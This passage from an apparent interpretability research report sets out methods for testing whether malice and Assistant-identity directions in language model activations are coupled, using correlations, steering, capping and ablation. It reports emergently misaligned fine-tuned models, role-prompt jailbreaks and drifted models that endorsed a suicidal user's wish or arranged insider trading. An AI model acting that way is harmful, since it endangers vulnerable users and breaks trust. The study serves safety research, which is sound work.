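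## Measuring whether the two directions are active together

Researchers measure whether two directions are active together by scoring text along both and checking whether the scores are related across separate answers, within conversations, and over the course of fine-tuning. Angles and overlap shares don't measure how often both are active at once, because they describe only how the directions are arranged in activation space.

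### Correlation across answers

The simplest method is to take answers that were not used to extract the directions and project each one's average activation onto the malice direction r and the Assistant direction q. Each answer then has two scores, and the correlation between them across answers shows whether malicious answers tend to be more or less Assistant-like than others.

The choice of tokens affects what the correlation means. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) projects activations from Qwen3-8B onto directions for evil, sycophancy and dishonesty, both at the last token of the prompt and averaged over the response. The model has written nothing by the last token of the prompt, so a correlation there can only come from the prompt. The experiment covers only 50 queries, so a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.28 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

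The correlation turns out to be a kind of cosine. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations x over the scored answers, and μ their mean. The covariance of the two scores is the average of rᵀ(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀq, which is rᵀΣq. Their variances are rᵀΣr and qᵀΣq, so

correlation = rᵀΣq / √((rᵀΣr)(qᵀΣq))

This is the cosine formula with Σ placed between the vectors, so the correlation gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The whitened cosine uses Σ⁻¹ instead, which gives those directions less weight.

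The earlier vectors u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1), with Σ = diag(100, 1), had a raw cosine of 0.98 and a whitened cosine of 0. The covariance of their scores is 100 × 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 9,999, and each score has a variance of 10,001, so their correlation is 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998. The first coordinate accounts for almost all of both scores, so they rise and fall together.

The whitened cosine is also a correlation, but between two different scores. Projecting onto u is not the best way to tell malicious answers from harmless ones, because the projection picks up all the ordinary variation in the first coordinate. The linear score that separates two groups most clearly, relative to its own standard deviation, uses the weights Σ⁻¹u. If researchers use these best linear readouts for both contrasts, the covariance of the scores is

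(Σ⁻¹u)ᵀ Σ (Σ⁻¹v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives exactly the whitened cosine, provided that the readouts and the correlation use the same covariance matrix. In the example, the readout weights are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The readout for u separates the groups by 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 for the plain projection, and it has no correlation with the readout for v.

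Two more pairs of vectors in the same space show how far the measures can diverge.

| Pair of directions | Raw cosine | Correlation of projections | Whitened cosine (correlation of best readouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.9998 |

The second pair is perpendicular but its projections are almost perfectly correlated, while the third is nearly parallel and its projections are uncorrelated. Measuring the cosine is therefore no substitute for measuring joint activity, or vice versa. If the plain projections correlate but the best readouts don't, the likely cause is a shared high-variance component such as answer length.

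Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, similarly prove that an image classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even if the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept's direction. They also test for dependence with kernel methods, which can detect relationships that a correlation misses. For example, malice might be high in answers far from the Assistant and in answers very close to it, but low in between. The correlation would then be near zero although the two scores are closely related, but a scatter plot would show the relationship.

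As with the cosine, researchers need to compare the correlation for malice with those for many other traits to see whether it stands out. They also need answers in which the identity score varies. If the model speaks as the Assistant throughout, most of the variation in that score will be noise, and the correlation will be weak however strong the true relationship is.

### Drift within conversations

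Lu and colleagues tracked models' positions on the Assistant Axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models they studied stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, regardless of which of three models played the user.

In some of these conversations, the drift came before harmful replies. Llama 3.3 70B at first responded cautiously to a user who was growing attached to it. Its score on the axis then fell slowly, and near the end it failed to recognise a mental health emergency and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The drift can also reverse. Qwen 3 32B scored far from the Assistant while playing a broker who arranged insider trading, and it gave unethical information whenever asked. After several ordinary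 requests for explanations, its score returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

In a larger experiment, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. Openings further from the Assistant end of the axis led to harmful answers more often. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harm. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

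The experiment measured the position before the harmful question arrived, so a harmful reply could not have caused it. But the role prompt was present in both turns and could have caused both the position and the harm. A demon, for example, is both unlike the Assistant and willing to help with ransomware. Researchers could test this by comparing the 10 openings that share a role. If the openings further from the Assistant still led to more harm, the role prompt alone could not explain the link. The experiment related the identity score to behaviour and not to another direction, so researchers could also project the second reply onto a malice direction.

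Long conversations are also a problem because almost everything in them changes with the number of turns. Two scores that both drift steadily will correlate even if neither affects the other. Correlating the changes from one turn to the next removes a steady trend. Another solution is to ask the same questions at every stage. *ContextEcho* (2026) put 25 fixed questions to each model at 12 points in a coding session of 1,242 turns. Across 23 models, the average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale where 3 is fully Assistant-like and 0 is fully drifted. Coding kept models near the Assistant in the short conversations, but evidently it doesn't always do so in long ones. *ContextEcho* measures the style of the replies, so a study of coupling would also need to project the model's activations onto the trait and identity directions at each point.

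It is better to keep a separate pair of scores for every turn than to average them over a whole conversation, because an average would hide a sudden switch. Danilov and colleagues found features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that are active when the model is immersed in a role or a story, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. One of the Gemma features was active in at least 97% of samples for three of the four role-played characters, but in only 4.3% of the Assistant's samples. Among the Assistant's samples, it was most often active when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16.2%), and the Assistant's replies sometimes became theatrical.

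### Features that are active together

Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most text, so researchers can count how often two of them are active in the same answer:

co-activation ratio = P(both active) / (P(first active) × P(second active))

If the features are independent, the expected ratio is 1. Suppose a malice feature is active in 10% of answers and an Assistant feature in 60%. If they are independent, both should be active in 6% of answers. If both are active in only 3%, the ratio is 0.5, and the malice feature tends to be active when the Assistant feature is off. However, if the Assistant feature is active in 90% of answers, its ratio with any other feature can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a value near 1 may only mean that the Assistant feature is nearly always on.

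Danilov and colleagues apply the same formula to features instead of answers. For the features that control tone and subject matter, they compare the number the Assistant shares with each role to the number expected by chance. At layer 22, the ratio was 2.03 for Jane, an English teacher, and 0.37 for a factory robot. But the features that make a speaker behave like the Assistant were most active in the robot, so the role closest to the Assistant depends on which features are counted.

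Their results also weaken the inference that the Assistant is malicious if malice features and Assistant features are active in the same answer, because many Assistant features stay active while the model plays someone else. A feature that leads the model to validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four roles. Another, which represents being an AI, was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples depending on the role. Story characters mostly lacked such features. The same co-activation could therefore appear whether the Assistant is malicious or only playing a villain. Comparing the villain with harmless roles helps, because only a larger overlap than those roles show would need further explanation.

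Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tuning makes features for manipulation more active and features for the assistant identity less active. For each model, they compared a version trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. They ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and subtracted each feature's average activity in the good-advice version from its average in the bad-advice version. Most of the features with the largest shifts had no obvious connection to alignment, but features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and role-play also rose, and features for refusal and empathy fell.

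OpenAI found that the Assistant feature's activation fell more than any other feature's in GPT-4o, and speculated that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, the activation should also fall when a model learns to talk like a harmless pirate, and a drop would indicate a changed persona rather than malice in particular.

These studies report averages, which can't show whether two features change in the same answers. Suppose the Assistant feature has an average activity of 10 before harmful training and 8 afterwards, and a third of the new model's answers are malicious. The feature might be at 4 in the malicious answers and still at 10 in the others, which would fit a rival character who sometimes takes over, or it might be at 8 in every answer, which would fit a general change in the Assistant. Measuring the feature separately in the malicious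 and harmless answers of a single misaligned model would distinguish these cases, and the activations already recorded should be enough.

Vetter and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant role. In that case, features that mark the assistant's turn could stay active alongside malice while features for the Assistant's usual traits became inactive, so the two groups are worth reporting separately.

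### Movement during fine-tuning

Joint activity can also appear across models, if models whose identity has moved further are also more misaligned. To test this in preliminary experiments on several families of open models, the experimenters extracted vectors for 48 to 200 roles from each original model and its fine-tuned versions, and measured how far each role had moved along the original Assistant Axis. They then subtracted the median movement of all the roles from the assistant role's movement. If the assistant role moves 6 units away from the Assistant end and the median role moves 4, the assistant role's excess movement is 2 units.

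In every family, models with a larger excess gave more misaligned answers. The total movement was much less informative about misalignment. Most of it was a single shift common to all the roles, and a control model that stayed aligned after fine-tuning also shifted. Another control became incoherent without becoming misaligned, and its axis rotated as far as the misaligned models' axes did.

Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. With three models, a perfect ranking in the predicted direction occurs by chance one time in six, and only the Qwen family had enough models for a significance test. The result is also consistent with either a corrupted Assistant or a rival character.

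Drake and Eberstadt plot the shift in each model's activations during fine-tuning. The horizontal coordinate is the shift's cosine with the instruct-minus-base direction, which they call the alignment axis, and the vertical coordinate is its cosine with the misalignment direction. The four models they trained from the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B had the following positions.

| Training data | Method | Alignment axis | Misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
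|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | LoRA | −0.75 to −0.80 | 0.11 | 3.4% |
| Secure code | LoRA | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | about 0.1% |
| Insecure code | All weights | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Secure code | All weights | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | about 0.2% |

Of the four models, only the one trained on insecure code with LoRA moved towards misalignment and gave a noticeable number of misaligned answers. All four moved about equally far back towards the base model along the alignment axis, so Drake and Eberstadt conclude that this movement does not by itself produce emergent misalignment.

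The misalignment rate also followed the vertical coordinate when they varied the size of the LoRA update, falling from 10.4% at the smallest size to 1.3% at the largest. Some of this agreement may be circular, because they extracted the misalignment direction from models trained with LoRA on insecure code, including some of the models on the plane. The pattern may also be specific to this model. Versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave few misaligned answers at any LoRA size, and Nadaf discusses the contrast between the two training methods but did not repeat it.

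In both the plane and the role-vector experiments, harmless training also moved models away from their starting identity, so raw movement is weak evidence of misalignment. The plane's horizontal axis is also a poor measure of who is speaking, which limits the plane's use for measuring coupling. Replacing that axis with the Assistant Axis, or with the assistant role's excess movement, would test whether a model that gains malice also changes its identity more than its benign control does.

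Researchers should take measurements at many points during training, not only before and after. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that representational drift oscillated throughout fine-tuning, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. If both scores oscillate, comparing two checkpoints could show either a positive or a negative relationship. Even a full set of checkpoints from one run provides much less evidence than the same number of independent models, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one. Costa and Vicente recommend tracking persona measures during harmful training and matched benign training, which would show whether the two scores move together only in the harmful runs.

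### Prompts as a common cause

When prompts vary, much of the correlation between two scores may come from the prompts. The user's latest message explained more than half of the variance in where replies fell on the Assistant Axis, and messages surely affect malice scores too. In a small example, a misaligned model gives two answers to a request for advice and two to a request for a poem.

| Prompt | Assistant score | Malice score |
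|---|---|---|
| Advice, first answer | 7 | 3 |
| Advice, second answer | 5 | 5 |
| Poem, first answer | 3 | 0 |
| Poem, second answer | 1 | 2 |

For each prompt, the more Assistant-like answer is the less malicious one, and subtracting each prompt's average from its scores gives a correlation of −1. Without this subtraction, the correlation over all four answers is 0.50, but only because requests for advice raise both the malice and Assistant scores.

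This subtraction is the best adjustment when researchers can sample many answers to each prompt, because it removes everything about the prompt, including what nobody thought to measure. It suits emergent misalignment well, since a misaligned model often gives both malicious and harmless answers to the same question. For most of their models, Drake and Eberstadt sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. Researchers could compute a within-prompt correlation from these answers without sampling more.

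Su and colleagues trained their models on the same user prompts with and without a trigger, so researchers can also compare the two scores on a single question with the malice switched on and off. But the trigger changes the prompt, and "Persona: evil" might move the identity score simply because it mentions a persona. A meaningless trigger word would be a better choice.

When each prompt has only one answer, as in logs of real conversations, researchers can use a partial correlation. This estimates how the malice score t and the identity score i would correlate if a third variable z were constant:

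partial correlation = (r_ti − r_tz × r_iz) / √((1 − r_tz²)(1 − r_iz²))

Suppose the malice and identity scores correlate at −0.40, and that z, how emotional the user's message is, correlates at 0.50 with the malice score and −0.70 with the identity score. The numerator is −0.40 + 0.35 = −0.05, the denominator is about 0.62, and the partial correlation is only −0.08. Differences in how emotional the messages were account for nearly all of the original correlation. A single variable will rarely capture everything relevant about a message, so it is better to predict both scores from an embedding (a vector that summarises the message's meaning) and correlate the prediction errors.

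Teneggi and Sulam explain the same idea with a classifier that recognises dogs. Its output may depend on whether a picture contains a stick, but no longer does once we know whether the picture contains a tail and paws. Unlike a partial correlation, their conditional tests don't assume linear relationships.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also hide real coupling. If a malicious Assistant sounds cold because it is malicious, holding coldness constant removes part of the relationship researchers want to measure. They should adjust for properties of the prompt, which exist before the model answers, and be wary of adjusting for properties of the answer.

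Matched benign fine-tuning controls for the possibility that malice and the Assistant were already correlated before harmful training. As with the cosine, the difference between the values after benign and harmful training is more informative than either value alone. If the within-prompt correlation were −0.33 after benign training and 0.20 after harmful training, the harmful training would have made malice tend to accompany the Assistant in answers to the same question.

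### Structures that correlation cannot separate

Even a careful correlation under natural prompts is consistent with several causal structures. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which score influences the other. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6, the model might compute the malice score as 0.6 times the identity score plus independent noise, or the identity score as 0.6 times the malice score plus independent noise. If the scores are normally distributed, both versions produce the same joint distribution, so collecting more answers can't distinguish them. The same correlation could also come from a single variable that both directions measure with some error. A negative correlation is also ambiguous, since it could come from a rival character or from malice that pushes the model out of the Assistant character.

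Holding the prompt constant doesn't remove every common cause either, because answers to the same prompt still differ in tone, length and opening words. The opening words matter because they are part of the input for everything the model generates after them. A sarcastic first sentence, sampled more or less at random, could raise the malice score and lower the Assistant score for the rest of the answer without either score affecting the other.

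Timing gives only partial evidence about cause. If the identity score changes a few tokens before the malice score, that counts against malice as the cause. But a third variable could affect the identity score first and malice later, and averaging a score over several tokens obscures which changed first.

Some combinations of trait and identity also rarely occur on natural prompts. A well-behaved model rarely produces a malicious answer that is still recognisably the Assistant's, and a misaligned model may rarely produce a harmless answer in the voice of its malicious character. The correlation then describes only the combinations that occur, so we can't use it to predict what the model would do if training or steering strengthened the Assistant while everything else stayed the same.

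## Intervening on the identity direction and measuring the trait

To find out whether the Assistant identity influences malice, researchers have to change the identity while the model runs and measure how malice changes. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from the intervention. That difference may still have nothing to do with the identity, because a crude intervention can reduce malice just by disrupting the model.

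### Layers and positions

The intervention has to come early enough for later layers to act on it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review experiments in which steering along persona directions worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late ones. They interpret the directions as early switches that do nothing once the model's way of answering is fixed. The effect can also take many layers to develop. When Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B-IT at layer 9 of 34, the model's position between the Assistant and the role-played characters changed most around layer 20. Researchers should therefore measure the malice score at several later layers.

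Lu and colleagues could change a model's identity by steering at a single middle layer, but activation capping only had useful effects when they applied it to several adjacent layers at once. Later layers can presumably rebuild the identity from the rest of the text if the intervention ends at too early a layer.

Researchers must also choose which tokens to intervene on. Lu and colleagues intervened at every token, including those in the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin capped the Assistant Axis only while the model wrote its replies, in a conversation where the user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to say that it is conscious. The replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but the scores on the user's messages barely changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis represents the user during the user's turn. If so, steering every token also changes how the model represents the user,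 and representing the user as a sober professional might be enough to improve the model's behavior.

Steering only the response tokens avoids this problem but can miss real effects. Danilov and colleagues used features to bring the Assistant back in the middle of a role, but this worked only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. The experiment is therefore worth running both ways.

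The model also carries its identity forward from its earlier replies. At each token, the attention mechanism stores keys and values that it uses when processing later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin took the same kind of conversation and edited only the stored vectors for the model's own past replies, shifting them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". Across 12 other questions, a judge's rating of the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. These results are preliminary, but the method is attractive for studying coupling because it changes the identity carried over from earlier replies without directly editing the text or the new reply's activations.

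### Adding, removing and capping

Suppose that projections onto a unit-length identity direction q normally lie between 5 and 25, averaging 18 for the Assistant and 9 for role-played characters. The table shows how different interventions would affect two tokens in this invented example.

| Intervention | Effect on the projection | Assistant token at 18 | Role-played token at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
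| Addition | Subtracts 10 | 8 | −3 |
| Removal to zero | Sets it to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal to the mean | Sets it to the role average, 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cap from above | Lowers it to 12 if it is higher | 12 | 7 |
| Cap from below | Raises it to 15 if it is lower | 18 | 15 |

Addition moves every token by the same amount, even those that don't need moving, which is why the role-played token ends up at −3. Herbster and colleagues steered models towards honesty and compassion, comparing addition with methods that act only on tokens below a threshold. Addition did the most damage to the models' general abilities and made their replies in long conversations more repetitive. The same is probably true of steering towards an identity.

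Capping is one of these selective methods. To keep the projection from falling below a threshold τ, Lu and colleagues use

x′ = x − min(x·q − τ, 0)q

For the role-played token, x·q − τ is 7 − 15 = −8, so the formula adds 8q and the projection becomes 15. For the Assistant token, the difference is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Replacing min with max caps the projection from above, which weakens the Assistant.

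When researchers replace an activation's component along the identity direction q with a mean value, the choice of mean determines what the experiment tests. Using the mean for role-played characters removes what distinguishes the Assistant along q. If researchers use the Assistant's own mean instead, the identity score stays at its usual level, so they can check whether malice still varies as much from answer to answer. If it does, variation along q was not causing the variation in malice.

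### Why removal to zero can mislead

Many experimenters remove a direction by setting its projection to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a baseline state for a model's activations. In the example above, no ordinary token has a projection below 5, so setting the projection to zero puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. If the malice then disappears, the unfamiliar state may be the cause, regardless of how much the Assistant identity contributed to the malice.

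An activation can have a normal projection onto the identity direction and still be abnormal, because the projection may not fit with the rest of the vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested three common types of intervention on real models, including one that changes activations along a single difference of means, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

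Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if it activates pathways the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which a hidden pathway produced the behaviour the experimenter had predicted, so the intervention appeared to confirm a mechanism the model did not normally use.

Removal can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving other evidence of the identity in place. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if the direction for number is removed perfectly, the choice of verb still shows whether the subject is singular or plural. Likewise, a model without its Assistant direction may still identify the Assistant by its polite phrasing or by the markers around its turn, so malice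 that survives the removal could still depend on the identity.

Guerner and colleagues deal with such correlations by combining each value of the concept with every version of the rest of the activation. For an identity direction, researchers could similarly replace each answer's projection with that of another answer chosen at random, a form of resample ablation. This breaks the link between the identity score and everything correlated with it, but it also creates combinations that would never occur naturally, the problem Grant and colleagues warn about.

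Every replacement value has drawbacks, so researchers should compare several. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, notes that results also depend on the outcome measure and on the data that supply the replacement values, and that experimenters often leave these choices implicit. A fall in malice is much more convincing if it appears with removal to the mean, resampling and capping than if it appears only with removal to zero.

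### Measuring the trait, and the reverse experiment

Before measuring malice, researchers need to check that the intervention changed the identity. Asking the model who it is works better than judging its manner, because its manner can change while its identity stays the same. Danilov and colleagues found features that make role-played characters reassure the user or keep offering help, as the Assistant would, while staying in character as a janitor or a dog.

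One way to measure the trait is to project the activations at a later layer onto the malice direction r. Part of any change in this malice score will come directly from the added vector rather than from the model's response to it. Suppose the identity direction q has a cosine of 0.3 with r, and a researcher adds 10q. The malice score immediately rises by 3, and much of that rise can persist because later layers add to the residual stream. If the score is 5 higher at a later layer, only about 2 of those units come from the model's response.

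Danilov and colleagues estimated the passive part by steering along randomly chosen features and fitting a line to predict the resulting movement from each feature's cosine with their identity axis. They then subtracted the prediction from the observed movement. Some features that make text more literary still moved the model towards the role-played characters, and suppressing them moved it towards the Assistant. The same correction would work for movement along a malice direction.

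A judged behaviour rate is closer to what people care about, but incoherent text can distort it. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are malicious, and an intervention turns 50 of the answers into nonsense, including 20 of the malicious ones. The rate falls from 40% to 20%, although 20 of the 50 coherent answers, or 40%, are still malicious. Researchers should report the rate among all answers, the rate among coherent answers, and the share of answers that are incoherent.

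The third measure is a log-probability margin:

margin = log P(malicious answer) − log P(harmless answer)

Both answers are fixed texts that respond to the same prompt. If the malicious answer has a log-probability of −90 and the other has −80, the margin is −10. An intervention that changes these to −110 and −82 lowers the margin to −28, making the malicious answer relatively less likely. General damage that changes them to −110 and −100 leaves the margin at −10. Measuring the margin requires no sampling, and it can reveal changes in a model that almost never gives malicious answers. However, the model might never write either text, so a shift in the margin may have no visible effect on behaviour.

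The reverse experiment steers along r and measures the identity, using the projection onto q and the model's answers about who it is. Researchers need it to tell whether the identity produces malice or malice shifts the identity. If both experiments use the same steering strength, the passive effect at the layer of intervention is the same in each, because the cosine is symmetric. A large difference between the effects at later layers therefore reflects how the model uses the directions.

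### What happened when researchers strengthened the Assistant

Lu and colleagues first confirmed that the Assistant Axis affects identity. They chose 50 roles, such as debugger and lawyer, that models normally play while describing themselves as AI, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen 3 32B in the debugger role gave its own name and developer. Steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. The new identities differed between models. Llama 3.3 70B was the most likely to take on a new identity and took on human and nonhuman ones equally often, while Qwen tended to become human and Gemma 2 27B nonhuman.

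Steering towards the Assistant also made the models less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts that assigned them a harmful role, but refusals increased only slightly. Usually the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a model assigned the role of an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. It is therefore unlikely that steering reduced compliance by damaging the models' general abilities, since a damaged model would be less able to give relevant alternatives.

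Capping gave a similar result with less interference. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 answers, close to the Assistant's own average. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose these settings using the same tests, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones. But capping also helped when they replayed separate conversations in which the model had drifted. For example, Llama had endorsed the suicidal user's wish, but with capping its reply acknowledged the user's distress and encouraged them to contact other people.

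OpenAI's experiments are a closer test of coupling because the models had become malicious through training. The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most in misaligned versions of GPT-4o and added each one back at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. Several reduced misalignment. The assistant feature had the strongest effect and kept both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. All the others that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

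Many of the ten most effective features were related to answering questions or giving advice, as one would expect of an Assistant. But one represents sad news, such as death notices and expressions of remorse. Grief seems unlikely to make a model more like the Assistant, so some features may reduce misalignment just by setting a tone that makes malice unlikely. The success of the assistant feature is better evidence about identity, since that feature also marks the start of the Assistant's turn.

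OpenAI also ran the opposite test, suppressing these features in the original, well-behaved model. Suppressing many of the best ones did little to make it misaligned, whereas steering with features for misaligned personas could make a model more or less misaligned. A weak Assistant therefore seems to make it easier for a malicious character to appear, but not to be enough to create one. If malice were just a low value of a single Assistant variable, suppressing the Assistant should have produced it.

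The preliminary experiments on how roles move during fine-tuning also tested steering. Steering against the shift common to all the roles reduced misalignment across the Qwen models. Steering against the excess movement of the default role, which the model takes when nobody assigns it a character, also reduced misalignment, but less. Steering against the common shift failed in Llama, where that shift did not point in the same direction as the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. A control model that stayed aligned also showed a common shift, so reversing the shift may mostly undo the effects of fine-tuning. The default-role result is weaker but more relevant to the Assistant, because the excess movements of the default and assistant roles were closely correlated across models.

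In all these experiments, strengthening the Assistant or moving the model back towards it tended to reduce misbehaviour. If malice were integrated into the Assistant, these interventions should have increased it, so the results are evidence against integration in these models. Lu and colleagues' jailbreaks provide only weak evidence, because the prompts supplied a rival character by telling the model to be someone else. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence, but its feature may have restored the original Assistant, so the test needs repeating with an identity direction from the misaligned model.

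### Independence, selectivity and additivity

Intervening on one identity and measuring one trait can't show whether the effect is specific. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, propose steering several concepts in turn and measuring the effect of each on all the others. They measure each effect as a change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a concept is present. Let S_ij be the change in concept j when researchers steer along the feature for concept i. Then

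independence of i = |S_ii| / (sum of |S_ji| over all other concepts j)

selectivity of i = |S_ii| / (sum of |S_ij| over all other concepts j)

A concept is independent if steering other features hardly changes it, and a feature is selective if steering it hardly changes other concepts. The following results for three directions are invented.

| Steered direction | Change in Assistant | Change in malice | Change in sarcasm |
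|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Malice | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Sarcasm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The independence of malice is 3.0/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and the selectivity of the Assistant direction is 4.0/(1.5 + 0.5) = 2. The individual entries show more about coupling than these summaries do. Steering the Assistant raises malice by 1.5, whereas steering malice raises the Assistant by only 0.2, which suggests that the influence runs mainly from the identity to the trait. The entries also show whether each effect is positive or negative, which the summaries omit.

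Mueller and colleagues used these measures on artificial sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They trained sparse autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features predicted only one concept, so by correlational measures they separated the concepts well. But steering with each concept's best feature often changed many other concepts along with the intended one. Average independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 and average selectivity from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder.

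A score below 1 means that the side effects add up to more than the intended effect, but each side effect can still be small if there are many other concepts. With eight other concepts, a selectivity of 0.5 means that the average side effect is a quarter as large as the intended effect. Scores from studies with different numbers of concepts are therefore not comparable. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest normal activation, so some of the side effects may come from pushing the model far outside its usual range. Even so, their results are a good reason not to assume that malice and the Assistant can be changed independently just because they are weakly correlated.

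Additivity, which Mueller and colleagues call disjointness, holds if steering two features at once has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. In the invented table, steering the Assistant direction alone raises malice by 1.5 and steering the malice direction alone raises it by 3.0, so steering both should raise it by 4.5 if the effects are additive. If the rise were 7 instead, the malice direction would be having more effect when the Assistant was stronger.

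In those experiments, the sums of the features' separate effects predicted their combined effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The features did not interact, yet each one still affected several concepts. Additivity between malice and the Assistant would therefore show only that the effect of one does not depend on the level of the other, not that they are uncoupled.

Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition, representational independence, in terms of activations instead of behaviour. Two directions r and q satisfy it if, at every layer in the chosen set:

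- ablating q leaves the cosine between the activation and r unchanged
- ablating r leaves the cosine between the activation and q unchanged.

Removing the identity direction can change the trait even when the two directions are orthogonal. Let r be the trait direction and q the identity direction, with q a unit vector. If r·q = 0, removing q from an activation x leaves its projection on r unchanged, since r·(x − (x·q)q) = r·x. This is guaranteed only at the layer where q is removed. Later layers receive a different input and may compute a different amount of r from it.

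For malice and the Assistant, researchers could plot the cosine between the activations and r at each layer, with and without q. The two sets of cosines are unlikely to match exactly in a real model, so researchers would need to compare the change with a baseline, for example the change caused by ablating an unrelated trait. If only one of the condition's two parts failed, that would indicate which direction influences the other.

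### Comparing malice with control traits

In another invented example, researchers set the activations' component along the Assistant identity direction to its mean, which lowers the rate of malicious answers from 40% to 10% in two misaligned models. They also measure five control traits, each of which starts at 40%.

| Model | Fall in malice | Average fall in controls | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
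| A | 30 points | 26 points | 4 points |
| B | 30 points | 2 points | 28 points |

In model B alone, malice depended on the identity far more than the other traits did, but a researcher who measured only malice would report the same result for both models.

The excess of 4 points in model A could easily be noise. If each rate comes from 500 independent answers, the standard error of the excess is just under 3 points in both models. The real uncertainty is probably larger because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Researchers should estimate it by resampling whole questions. They should also look at each control separately. If the five control falls in model A were 20, 24, 26, 28 and 32 points, the fall for malice would be within their range.

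The controls need similar starting rates for this comparison to work. A trait that appears in 5% of answers cannot fall by more than 5 percentage points, however strongly it depends on the Assistant. Measuring the change in log-odds helps. A fall from 40% to 10% is a change of −1.79 in log-odds, and a fall from 5% to 1% is a change of −1.65, so the two effects are nearly the same size on that scale, although the first is 30 percentage points and the second is 4.

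The choice of controls matters too, because the identity direction affects a whole group of traits. Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". The completions mentioned more agreeable traits, such as being friendly and kind. Gemma's also described a less extraverted and less neurotic character, and Llama's a less curious and creative one. Intervening on the identity direction could therefore change malice just by changing how pleasant the character is. Measuring impatience and coldness as controls would test for this, since both are unpleasant without being malicious. If both fell by 25 points in model B while arithmetic and grammar hardly changed, the intervention would be affecting unpleasantness in general.

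Researchers should also strengthen the Assistant identity in model B. If malice rises from 40% to 60% while the controls stay about the same, the model meets the growth condition as well as the dependence condition. But if malice falls both when they weaken the identity and when they strengthen it, any large movement along the identity direction probably disrupts malice.

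## Ruling out shared geometry and general damage

Ablating the Assistant direction can reduce malice more than it reduces the control traits even if the Assistant has no influence on malice. The two directions may overlap, so that ablating one removes part of the other, or a strong intervention may damage whatever the model uses to produce malice. Researchers need separate controls for these two possibilities.

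### What an overlap removes by itself

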